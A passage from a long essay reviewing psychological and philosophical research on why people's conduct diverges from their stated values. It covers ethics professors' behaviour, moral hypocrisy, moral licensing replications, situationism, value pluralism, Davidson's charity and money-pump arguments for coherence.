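Values are more general than almost any attitude, so we should expect them to predict single acts poorly. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are Value–Behavior Relations Stronger Than Previously Thought?*, describe the links usually found between values and behavior as weak to moderate, which conventionally means correlations of roughly .1 to .3. They found stronger links among people who considered the value in question very important.

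Some values predict behaviour better than others. Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz (2003), as summarised by Skimina and colleagues, chose behaviours that ought to express each of the ten values and asked how often people did them. Stimulation, tradition and hedonism had the strongest links with behaviour. Benevolence, which covers honesty and kindness to people one is close to, had one of the weakest links, along with security, achievement and conformity.

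A weak correlation between valuing benevolence and acting on it doesn't necessarily mean that people neglect benevolence. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms hide the link. If nearly everyone visits a sick parent, whether out of love or because relatives would talk, you can't tell from the visits who values benevolence most. A correlation only measures whether people who value something more also do more of it, so it can be zero even when everyone lives up to the value. If three people think they should give 4%, 6% and 10% of their income but give 2%, 3% and 5%, the correlation is perfect, even though all three give less than they think they should.

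People can also do the same thing for opposing reasons, which can hide the link between values and behavior. One person may give generously because they care about others, and another because they want to look rich. Skimina and colleagues cite earlier work that calls such acts value-ambivalent. Across a group, the two motives cancel out, so generosity seems unrelated to values even though each person is acting on theirs. Someone who values kindness highly may also not act on it because they value success even more.

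### What ethics professors condemn and what they do

If people fall short of their values because they haven't thought hard enough about them, professional ethicists should do better. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011; final version published in 2014 as *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*), Schwitzgebel and Rust compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields at American universities. The professors rated acts from very morally bad to very morally good, then answered questions about their own conduct. For some acts, the researchers also gathered independent evidence, for example by looking up voting records and sending each professor up to three emails that seemed to come from students.

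| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad not to answer students' emails | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Average replies to the three emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Bad not to be marked as an organ donor on one's driving licence | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Reported being marked as a donor | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Reported eating it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
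| Share of income a typical professor should give to charity | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Share of income they reported giving | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

(The charity figures leave out people who answered zero.)

Ethicists held stricter standards on several issues but behaved no better overall. The three groups averaged 4.4, 4.3 and 4.5 on a seven-point score that combined different kinds of behaviour. The charity figures are the clearest sign that people fell short of their own standards, because they compare what professors thought someone like them should give with what they gave. The other rows are harder to interpret, because someone can think it good to donate blood without thinking everybody has to.

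Ethicists were also no more consistent overall than other professors. Across all the issues, the average correlation between professors' moral ratings and their conduct was .20 for ethicists, .24 for other philosophers and .16 for non-philosophers, differences small enough to be due to chance. The order varied by issue. Opinions about how much professors should give predicted reported giving best among non-philosophers (.62) and worst among ethicists (.33), but ratings of voting correlated with voting records most strongly among ethicists (.36, compared with .14 for other philosophers and .01 for non-philosophers).

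All three groups voted equally often, so the voting result is weak evidence that moral reflection changes behavior. If ethicists' principles had led them to vote, they should have voted more often than the others, or at least at a different rate. Schwitzgebel and Rust point out that the opposite explanation fits well: professors vote or stay at home for other reasons, and the ethicists among them then adjust their opinions to match. A close match between people's stated values and their behavior may therefore mean that the behavior shaped the values.

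People's reports of their own conduct were also unreliable. Of the 122 professors who said they answered every student email and had certainly received all three test messages, only 31% answered them all. Some said later that they had been thinking only of students whose names they knew. Across the whole sample, the reply rate professors claimed had a correlation of .14 with their actual replies. Those who called it wrong to ignore students replied hardly more often than the others (63% against 61%).

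Schönegger and Wagner repeated the survey in German and again found that ethicists behaved no better on average, though they reported eating less meat (described in Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022, *The moral behavior of ethics professors*). Hou, Ding and Yu also surveyed 368 professors in mainland China and found no clear difference between ethicists and other professors on most issues. Only about 8% of the professors they contacted replied, so their sample may not be representative.

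### Appearing fair

*In a Very Different Voice* (Daniel Batson and colleagues, 1997) describes an experiment in which students assigned one task to themselves and another to a second participant. They would never meet this participant, who would believe that the tasks had been assigned by chance. One task earned raffle tickets, while the other was dull and earned nothing. Most students took the better task, although few of them said afterwards that giving it to themselves was the most moral way to assign the tasks.

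In the next version, the researchers told the students that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, for example by flipping a coin, and gave them one. Half of the 20 students flipped it. Nine of those ten got the better task, which a fair coin would produce only about 1% of the time. Some of them must have flipped again, decided afterwards which side counted, or ignored the result. Students who scored higher on questionnaires about moral responsibility were more likely to flip the coin, but those who flipped it were no more likely to give the other person the better task.

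Batson calls this moral hypocrisy, meaning wanting to appear moral, even to oneself, while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. In a follow-up experiment (1999), some students made the decision in front of a mirror, which tends to make people compare their conduct with their standards. Half of those who flipped the coin in front of the mirror gave the other person the better task, which is the proportion expected from a fair coin.

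These experiments were small. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy* also lists a failed attempt in 2024 to repeat a related, well-known experiment in which people judged their own unfair choice more leniently than a stranger's.

### Imagined and real choices

Asking people what they would do in a particular case should predict their behavior better than asking about their values, because the question is about the act itself. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this with a version of the boxcar problem. In a laboratory, a student saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered any shocks.

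Of the 192 students who had to decide whether to press a button that would shock one mouse instead of five, 16% left the five to be shocked. Among 83 others who only read about the situation, 34% said they would do the same. The first group had also rated ten imaginary dilemmas a week or two earlier. Those ratings did not clearly predict whether they pressed the button, but students who had been more willing to sacrifice one for many had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable.

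Two weaknesses limit what this result shows. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shocks would come, the students answered 55% on average, so many seriously doubted that the shocks were real. Leaving out the few who were completely certain did not change the results. The lack of a link between ratings and conduct is also less certain than it sounds. In the group that only read about the mice, the ratings predicted answers with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no link. For the real choice the ratio was 1.35, but the margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. Bostyn and Roets (2019) reply in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that their sample was large enough to detect a link of that strength 97% of the time.

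A larger experiment with human victims did find a link between people's answers to imaginary dilemmas and their real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose between letting two people receive real electric shocks and redirecting the shock to a third person. According to the paper's abstract, the answers "moderately" predicted the choice. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. When participants faced the same choice again, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly.

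None of these participants had anything to gain. When people do, they may behave worse in real choices than in hypothetical ones. Bostyn and colleagues cite an experiment by FeldmanHall and others (2012) in which people were more willing to hurt someone for money when the money and pain were real than when they were imaginary.

### Does a good deed excuse a bad one?

The choices people face in laboratory studies are rare in daily life, so Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2014) asked people about their ordinary experiences. For *Morality in Everyday Life*, they messaged 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada by phone five times a day for three days, asking whether they had done, received, seen or heard of anything moral or immoral in the past hour. People mentioned such an event in about 29% of more than 13,000 replies. Religious and non-religious people reported doing good and bad things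 about equally often, so professing a religious morality was not associated with better self-reported conduct.

Hofmann and colleagues also found that people who had done something good earlier in the day were more likely than usual to report doing something bad later. Psychologists call this moral licensing. The idea is that doing good makes people feel freer to behave badly afterwards. If this were common, acting on a value would make a person's next act less consistent with it.

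Laboratory evidence for moral licensing looks weaker than it once did. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* combined 91 studies and put the effect at 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small but would matter if it happened every day. The best-known experiment, by Monin and Miller (2001), found that people who had shown they were not prejudiced then felt freer to favour a white man for a job. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that a repeat in many laboratories found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 originally. *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* (Chambers, 2024) reports that a newer preregistered attempt found no reliable effect.

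In one experiment, people who wrote about their own good qualities gave less to charity afterwards. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* did not find this effect, even with 940 participants in the last attempt. Ferguson and colleagues cite another laboratory where the same writing task made people more generous.

Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest check, in *Moral Licensing*. They randomly selected experiments from the literature and repeated them online with two and a half times as many participants as the originals, which gave 25 findings to compare.

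| After a good deed, people behaved | Original studies | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Worse (licensing) | 73% | 8% |
| Better (consistency) | 4% | 20% |
| About the same | 24% | 72% |

Most of the original studies were too small. A typical one had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size Donnelly and colleagues found. Licensing may still exist under particular conditions. Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 results and found it only in studies that measured bad acts, such as cheating, rather than a lack of good ones. However, people who agreed to a small charitable request became more willing to agree to a larger one.

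Moral licensing may also depend on having an audience. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, an analysis of 115 experiments, found a clear effect when others were watching (0.51) and none when they were not (−0.01). If that is right, people who license themselves are relying on a good reputation rather than a private tally of good deeds. This would also help explain the weak results online, where participants are usually anonymous.

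### Four explanations of a gap

A fourth possible explanation for why Marta bought the cheap shirt is that she never meant what she said about garment workers' pay. Each of the four explanations would produce different evidence.

| Explanation | In Marta's case | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincere statement | She says it because it sounds good | She stops saying it when nobody would approve |
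| Weakness of will | She believes as she pays that she is doing wrong | She admits the fault and welcomes help in avoiding it |
| A competing value wins | She cares more about the household budget | She defends her choice, and pays more when she can afford to |
| The value was never applied | She doesn't think about the workers | A reminder changes what she buys |

Correlations can't distinguish these explanations, because each one predicts a weaker link between stated values and behaviour. An experiment can, if it changes something that matters under only some of them. Batson did this by placing students in front of a mirror, which made them more likely to obey the coin they had flipped. They may have flipped it to impress the researcher, but a mirror adds no new audience, so it should have had no effect if they were only pretending to care about fairness. At least some of them seem to have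 held a standard that they otherwise managed not to apply.

The experiment with repeated shocks gives good evidence of a competing value, fairness. In the second round, many participants spared whoever had suffered in the first, as a concern for fairness would predict. Their talk of fairness would not be enough alone, because people can invent reasons after the fact, as the choice-blindness experiment showed. In the seminary experiment, some of the hurried students seem never to have applied the value of helping others, while others put a competing duty first.

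Research on planning provides evidence about weakness of will. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found that people were considerably more likely to reach a goal if they had decided in advance when and where they would act. Such a plan wouldn't help someone who never meant to act, so these people's goals were probably sincere. But planning helps people who forget as well as people who are tempted, so its benefit doesn't show whether someone would otherwise have failed through weakness of will or because they forgot a value.

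Reminders can test whether people fail to act on their values because they forget them. Verplanken and Holland (2002), in *Motivated Decision Making*, found that bringing environmental values to mind led people to choose greener products, but only if those values were already central to how they saw themselves. Subtle reminders, such as flags and banknotes, have often failed to produce effects in larger studies, so this result needs more support. Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation for ethics professors, who teach and write about charity yet report giving no larger a share of their income than colleagues in other departments.

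## Philosophical arguments over whether people have one value system

People act inconsistently on the values they state, and it is often hard to tell whether the cause is insincerity, weakness or a competing value. Some philosophers go further and argue that most people have no single value system, citing either the way conduct varies between situations or the variety of values themselves. Donald Davidson took nearly the opposite view, arguing that nobody could count as having beliefs and desires unless those beliefs and desires mostly fitted together.

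### The argument from conduct

Gilbert Harman and John Doris began the current debate in the late 1990s by attacking a view of character that goes back to Aristotle, which holds that a virtue such as honesty is a lasting disposition that shows in all sorts of circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reconstructs their reasoning roughly as follows.

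1. If most people had virtues or vices of this kind, systematic observation would show most people behaving accordingly across very different situations.
2. Systematic observation does not show this.
3. Therefore, most people do not have such virtues or vices.

Harman and Doris supported the second premise mainly with experiments on helping, including the ones with the hurried seminarians and the dime in the phone booth. They were struck more by how small a thing seemed to decide whether people helped than by how many people failed to help.

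In *Character and Consistency*, Doris (2002) argues that a person has a trait only if they are markedly more likely than chance to show the matching behaviour when the occasion calls for it, though they needn't do so every time. Some of those occasions must also be difficult enough that many other people fail. For example, chatting at a party where everyone chats is little evidence of being outgoing. Doris then divides the traditional view of character into three claims.

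| Claim | Meaning | Doris's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A trait shows itself across very different situations | Rejects |
| Stability | A trait shows itself whenever much the same situation recurs | Accepts a version |
| Evaluative integration | People with one good trait are likelier to have other good traits | Rejects |

Doris proposes "local" traits instead of broad ones. These are so narrow that a person might always help in one situation and never in another that looks much the same.

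Aristotle held a much stronger form of the third claim, that nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all. For example, a soldier can't know whether to fight to the death without knowing whether the cause is just, so real courage seems to require justice. Doris replies that people can show one good trait without another, even within one area of life. A queen who says "Let them eat cake" is being honest but not compassionate.

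Harman went further than Doris and wrote in 1999 that there may be "no such thing as character". Harman thinks people believe in character largely because they explain one another's acts by what each person is like and overlook the circumstances, a habit psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Harman weakened the claim in *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009), which says that social psychology makes it less obvious that character traits exist but does not demonstrate that they don't. He compares people who trust their own impressions of character to psychotherapists who trust their method because of personal experience. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, doubts that the error is as common in everyday life as in the laboratory. If Clarke is right, what we know of our friends is better evidence of their character than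 Harman allows.

Even if Harman and Doris's argument against character traits succeeds, it needs another premise to apply to values. A man who thinks honesty matters enormously but lies whenever he is embarrassed lacks the trait of honesty but may still value it. To show that he doesn't, Harman and Doris would have to add that anyone who really ranks honesty highly acts honestly in most situations, which would make weakness of will nearly impossible by definition.

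Several replies question whether the experiments reveal inconsistency. Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, accepts the findings but argues that the experimental situations are poor tests of a character trait. Rachana Kamtekar argues that virtuous people should be consistent when judged by their own values, goals and plans, so conduct that looks erratic to an observer may make sense to the person. This is a fair point about Marta's rule for colleagues and children, as long as a person's outlook also predicts what they will do next, as an if-then pattern does.

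Christian Miller takes a middle position. He agrees that most people lack the virtues but thinks they still have broad traits. According to a review of his 2014 book, *Character and Moral Psychology*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, these "mixed" traits operate across a wide range of situations but lead to good behaviour in only some of them. For example, a woman might help people readily when she is cheerful or feels guilty but hold back when she might look foolish, and do so at work, in the street and on holiday. An observer who counted her kind acts would call her inconsistent, even though the same few dispositions shape her behaviour in all three settings.

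The label "mixed" explains little by itself, because it fits anyone who sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't. But if Miller is right, knowing that fear of embarrassment stops Priya from helping at work should help us a good deal in predicting what she will do in the street, whereas if Doris is right, it may help very little. The helping experiments can't show who is right, because they observed each participant only once.

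Defenders of virtue ethics most often reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Aristotle thought most people avoid bad acts because they fear punishment, not because they find the acts shameful. The philosopher Michael DePaul suggests that the experiments came out much as Plato would have predicted. Virtue ethics can still describe how people should live if virtue is rare, although Doris doubts that such an ideal is of much practical use to people who will never reach it. But defenders who give this reply concede Harman and Doris's point about how most people actually are.

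### The argument from plurality

Someone who always acted on their values might still have no single value system, if those values don't fit into one. Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all worth pursuing for their own sake, that they conflict, and that no formula fixes how much of one is worth giving up for another. Philosophers call this view value pluralism, while monists hold that there is only one basic value, such as happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* points out that people can be pluralists in a weaker sense, by accepting many values in daily life while thinking that all contribute to one deeper value. People who hold this weaker view can still have a single value system.

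Thomas Nagel's *The Fragmentation of Value* (1977) traces conflicts between values to their different sources, which include obligations to particular people, rights that everyone has, the general welfare, the worth of things like art and knowledge, and a person's commitment to their own projects. Some of these reasons depend on who the person is and others do not, yet the person must weigh them all in a single decision. The paper distinguishes such dilemmas from choices that are hard because of uncertainty. Choosing between surgery and chemotherapy is hard when nobody knows which will work better, but more information would settle it. In a dilemma, the facts may already be clear and each option may have decisive reasons behind it. A coin toss would be harmless if the reasons were evenly balanced, but in a dilemma either choice goes against reasons that nothing has outweighed.

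Bernard Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and conflicts between desires. Someone who believes both that the last train leaves at six and that it leaves at five will drop one belief on seeing the timetable. Someone who wants both to go to a party and to stay at home may go to the party and still wish they were at home. Williams thought that conflicting obligations are more like conflicting desires. A father who breaks a promise to a friend because his child is ill may be right to do so and still feel that he owes the friend something.

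If so, feeling torn doesn't show that a person's values contradict each other, though someone who feels torn falls short of Harry Frankfurt's ideal of being wholehearted about what one cares about. Regret also doesn't show that there are several basic values, because a father who cared only about happiness could still regret his friend's disappointment.

### Values without a common scale

Two values are incommensurable if they have no common measure. The idea comes from Greek mathematics. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. The diagonal is still longer than the side, so things without a common unit can sometimes be ranked. Philosophers who call values incommensurable often mean something stronger, that the values can't even be ranked.

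The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains the main argument with an example from Joseph Raz. Someone could be equally successful as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal in value, a legal career with slightly better pay would be better than the musical one. But a small pay rise doesn't seem to settle the matter. So neither career is better than the other, and they aren't equal either.

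Some philosophers reject that conclusion. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague, so in a middle zone it is neither true nor false that one career is better. Ruth Chang thinks the careers are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She points out that Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, and that a series of small improvements leads from the bad sculptor to Michelangelo. It would be odd if one of those improvements made comparison with Mozart impossible. Donald Regan thinks that either one career is better or they are precisely equal, and that people may misjudge such complicated cases. Whichever of them is right about value, a person who can't rank the careers has a gap in their own ordering.

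A person can have many values and still order them. The simplest order gives one value absolute priority, so that any amount of it outweighs any amount of another. Nagel finds this implausible as a general rule, because a large enough amount of the lesser value will usually outweigh a little of the greater one. A more flexible order can settle different conflicts in different ways. A nurse might go by the patient's wishes when honesty conflicts with kindness, and by the patient's safety when honesty conflicts with loyalty to a colleague. She has no master value that measures all the others, but she can still resolve each of these conflicts. Henry Richardson calls this weak commensurability. Some philosophers, including Williams, reject even this and hold that some conflicts have no true ranking.

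Even if Williams is right, people can still rank their own values. The person in Raz's example who becomes a clarinettist rather than a lawyer may put practice before money for the rest of her life without thinking that music is better than law. Pluralism is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that there is one correct ordering of values than to the idea that a given person has an ordering of her own.

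Gaps in an ordering can still leave a person worse off after a series of choices. Suppose the chooser starts with an offer of the better-paid legal career. She swaps it for the musical career, and later swaps that for the legal career at the original, lower pay. In each swap, she ranks neither option above the other, so both swaps are reasonable by her own ranking. But she ends up with something she ranks below what she started with. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up and refusing a worse version of it.

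### Davidson's argument for coherence

Donald Davidson asked how anyone could understand a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what the speaker's sentences mean, and vice versa. Davidson thought the interpreter could solve this problem by assuming that the speaker is largely rational and has largely true beliefs. If the speaker utters the same sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter takes it to mean that it is raining. Without that assumption, the sentence could just as well mean that the sky is clear, because the speaker might always be wrong about the weather.

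Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into correspondence (how beliefs fit the world) and coherence (how they fit each other). We have to interpret desires charitably too. When a man fills a glass at the tap and drinks, we suppose that he wanted water and thought the tap would supply it. We could instead suppose that he hates water and believes drinking it makes it vanish from the earth, but then we would have to invent a new strange belief to explain nearly everything else he did.

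Davidson went beyond giving advice to interpreters. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he inferred from the constraints on interpretation that attributing beliefs correctly requires norms of coherence and rationality. On this view, a creature whose movements and noises fitted no pattern would have no values at all, rather than wildly incoherent ones. This inference is open to dispute. If beliefs and desires are brain states that exist whether or not anyone can detect them, the limits of interpretation may show only how much we can know about other people's minds.

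Even if the bolder step is sound, it requires much less coherence than a single value system would. The students who chose one bet but priced the other higher are easy to understand, because they wanted to win money and understood the prizes and the odds. We can recognize the conflict in their answers only because so much else about them makes sense. Davidson accepted that people make mistakes and act against their better judgment, as long as they are largely rational otherwise.

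Most of that background is also mundane, such as Marta's beliefs that shops sell shirts, that shirts cost money and that her daughter is six. Thousands of such beliefs can be fully consistent even if she has no settled view of how much fairness is worth in pounds. Charity doesn't require her to apply the same priorities at home, at work and in a shop. Doris's fragmented people would pass Davidson's test, because each local trait makes sense in its own situation.

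The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a principle that requires even less coherence. It asks interpreters to credit people with the attitudes the interpreters would have in the same position, including understandable mistakes. Most readers of the disease problem can feel drawn to a different answer in each version, so they can understand someone whose answer changes with the wording without assuming that the person's preferences are really consistent.

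### Why behaviour alone can't reveal values

Davidson's interpreter needed charity because the speaker's beliefs and the meanings of their words are both unknown. Values raise a similar problem, because conduct depends both on what people value and on how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that even if an observer knew what a person would do in every possible situation, any set of values would fit that conduct, given a suitable decision rule.

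For example, Marta chooses between two shirts and buys the cheap one. The numbers represent how much she values each option.

| Cheap shirt | Fairly made shirt | Decision rule | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Take whichever she values more | Cheap shirt |
| 0 | 1 | Take whichever she values less | Cheap shirt |
| 0 | 0 | Take the cheaper one, whatever she values | Cheap shirt |
| 0 | 1 | Take whichever she values more, but overlook anything out of sight | Cheap shirt |

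The second and third rows are absurd, but they fit the purchase as well as the others do, and observing more of Marta's purchases won't rule them out. If *R* is Marta's values and *p* is her decision rule, then *p*(*R*) is her resulting behaviour. The opposite rule, −*p*, does with any values what *p* would do with their negatives. Applying it to the negative of Marta's values gives (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), which is the same behaviour. So for every account on which she pursues what she values, there is another on which she values the reverse and always acts against her values.

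Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given combination of values and a decision rule. Reversing both the values and the rule adds only a few symbols to the program, so the reversed account is about as simple as the original. The account in the third row needs little more than a list of what Marta does.

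They also argue, less conclusively, that a sensible account will be more complicated than these absurd ones, because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. A sensible account might still be the shortest way to generate everything a person does, even if it is long. That would rule out the third row, but not the reversal, which adds almost no length to the original account, whatever that account is.

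The problem also arises in realistic cases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who must call or fold with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent Bob beat her, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. Both explanations make her call sensible, even though they give her opposite aims in this hand.

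An observer can choose between such explanations only by assuming something that behaviour can't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A common one is that people choose each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, so they choose better options more often. If Marta values the cheap shirt at 1 and the other at 0, she should buy the cheap one about 73% of the time (*e*/(*e* + 1)). The assumption allows for occasional mistakes, and it rules out the second and third rows of the table if she keeps buying cheap shirts. But if Marta makes the same mistake every time, by overlooking the garment workers, the observer will wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about them.

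The observer could bring back the fourth row by making a more specific assumption, that people neglect what they can't see and that their choices after a reminder are a better guide to their values. If a label about wages led Marta to buy the other shirt, her earlier purchases would then count as oversights. Another observer could say that the label merely embarrassed her. Asking her doesn't avoid the difficulty, because her answer is also behaviour, and taking it at face value means assuming that people usually say what they value.

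Examining a person's brain could also help. If we could see that Alice's decision depended on the odds given by the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which processes in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

People judge one another's mistakes every day and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share many of these assumptions. But they also cite research that shows the limits of this agreement, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Davidson's principle of charity is also an assumption of this kind. It rules out interpreting Marta as someone who always defeats herself, but it isn't enough to determine whether she is thrifty or forgetful.

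How coherent someone's values appear therefore depends partly on which of their answers an observer treats as mistakes. For example, the student who priced a long shot above the safer bet he preferred to play refused to change his answers. If his prices were mistakes, he consistently preferred safety, but if he meant both answers, he weighed safety against winnings in two different ways. The wider results don't favour treating only the prices as mistakes, because students neglected the possible losses when pricing bets and neglected the size of the prizes when choosing between them.

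## Whether values should be made coherent, and whether reflection would do it

Some philosophers think people should resolve conflicts among their preferences because other people can exploit incoherent ones. Others think so because inner conflict makes a person's life worse. Critics have challenged both arguments, and even if one of them succeeds, a person still has to decide which of the conflicting preferences to give up.

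### Money pumps

*Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates the first argument with a university dean in 1955 who has three contracts for a new professor. She prefers the full professorship to the associate one because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. She prefers the associate post to the assistant one for the same reason. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because the difference in pay between those two is large. She starts with the full professorship, and the dean charges her $20 for each swap.

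| Gives up | Gets | Why she agrees | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full professor, $5,000 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | Much better pay | $20 |
| Assistant professor, $6,000 | Associate professor, $5,500 | More prestige for slightly less pay | $40 |
| Associate professor, $5,500 | Full professor, $5,000 | More prestige for slightly less pay | $60 |

She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the process. According to the argument, her preferences are irrational because they lead her to pay for something she could have kept for free.

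Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that critics dispute both steps of this reasoning: that circular preferences expose a person to exploitation, and that a person open to exploitation can't be rational. The standard argument also applies only to circular preferences. The coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar violates transitivity without having circular preferences, so the argument doesn't apply to him.

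An obvious objection to the first step is that the professor can refuse to trade. If she knows about all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the last one. She would accept the third swap if she got that far, so accepting the second would lead her back to the full professorship, $60 poorer. She would rather stop after the first swap, having paid $20 for a contract she prefers to her original one.

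*Money-Pump Arguments* accepts this objection but describes another series of offers that leads even people who plan ahead to pay for what they already have. The dean first offers to let the professor keep the full professorship for a small fee and end the conversation. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for the associate post at no charge, and if she refuses that too, for the assistant post. She knows she would accept the last offer, so refusing the second would leave her with the assistant post. She prefers the associate post to that, so she would accept the second offer. Her first choice is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship minus a small fee. She prefers the full professorship even with the fee, so she pays, although she could have kept it for nothing by refusing all three offers.

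She could also resolve at the start to refuse everything and keep to that plan. The book rejects this defence on the assumption that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. By that standard, a professor who prefers the assistant post has no reason to turn it down when the dean finally offers it. Anyone who thinks it can be rational to keep a resolution for its own sake will reject that assumption.

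Some apparent circles in people's preferences disappear when we describe the options more fully. One man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he would feel like a coward if he turned down the mountains to stay in. "Staying at home" and "staying at home out of cowardice" are different options for him, just as the last apple and one of several apples were different options for Erna.

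The professor's preferences really are circular. She prefers the full professorship to the associate post, the associate post to the assistant post, and the assistant post to the full professorship. She could break the circle by reversing any one of these preferences. If she reverses the first, the associate post ranks highest. If she reverses the second, the assistant post does, and if she reverses the third, the full professorship does. All three rankings protect her from the dean equally well, so the argument gives her no reason to choose one over another.

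The researcher Katja Grace asks whether an incoherent person has a reason to become coherent. By the professor's own standards, her $60 bought three improvements, each worth its price. It isn't obvious why she should judge her preferences by her total loss rather than the gain at each step. Grace also imagines someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. That person is implicitly indifferent between $1 and $2, and by similar steps between almost any two things. Becoming more coherent would therefore seem no better to them than becoming less coherent.

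Grace notes, however, that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything. The professor presumably also wants to keep her money and dislikes being fooled, which gives her a reason to break the circle. If so, her reason for becoming coherent is only as strong as the other values it serves. This fits what Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did, since some of them kept their conflicting answers even after seeing how the experimenter could exploit them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise thinks that avoiding money pumps may be part of the reason to think about ethics, but that it leaves out much of why he cares about ethics.

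### Wholeheartedness and the integrated self

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, starts from people's ability to step back from their desires and approve or disapprove of them. In his view, a desire gives someone a reason to act only if they accept it as their own. He imagines a father who loves his son and has a sudden urge to kill him. Frankfurt thinks the urge gives the father no reason to act, because he doesn't really want to kill his son. Some philosophers would say instead that it gives him a weak reason, which his love outweighs.

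People are wholehearted, on this account, when they act on a desire they want to act on and nothing else in their will opposes it. They may still have urges they have disowned, as the father does, but they can't be on both sides of a conflict, like the doctor who always takes the extra shift and always thinks she has chosen wrongly. In an earlier essay, *The Faintest Passion*, Frankfurt called ambivalence a disease of the will. He also thinks that caring about something unifies a person over time. Someone who cares about a friend wants to go on caring, whereas someone flicking away a crumb wouldn't mind losing the desire to do it.

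Cottingham, in *Integrity and Fragmentation* (2010), defends a similar ideal because he thinks an integrated life is more stable. He accepts that someone can live quite well for years with goals that don't fit together, but compares this to holding a true belief by luck. His example is a local politician who wants both to serve the public and to show off with a grand house. At first the politician refuses bribes, though it takes effort. Later, as a minister, he has much more to gain and thinks he is unlikely to be caught, so he cheats on his expenses. Cottingham argues that a politician who understood his own ambitions and how they fitted together would have resisted.

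The example is invented, and a situationist would explain it differently. More of May's pupils cheated when the teacher left the room, and promotion puts the minister in much the same position. To test Cottingham's claim, researchers would have to measure how integrated people were and then see who resisted temptation. The closest evidence is discouraging, since ethics professors behaved no better than their colleagues in the studies, but studying ethics isn't the same as the self-knowledge Cottingham has in mind.

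Cottingham doesn't think integration is enough for a good life. A crook who loves only money and power, and lies without inner conflict, is thoroughly integrated. Frankfurt accepts that a wholehearted person can be wicked, but he thinks things are important to people only because of what they care about. Cottingham replies that people have to bring their lives into line with values they did not create. Whichever of them is right, making a cruel person more coherent could be bad for other people, because it could remove doubts that might have held that person back.

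### When a divided response may be the right one

*Forgiveness and the Rat Man* discusses David Velleman's argument against Frankfurt, which uses the case of one of Freud's patients, known as the Rat Man. The patient both loved and hated his father, and he felt similarly divided about the woman he loved. He once took a stone out of the road so that her carriage would not hit it, then felt compelled to go back and return it to the road. Velleman blames the man's illness on his refusal to accept the hatred as his own, rather than on the ambivalence itself. Had he accepted both feelings, each might have moderated the other.

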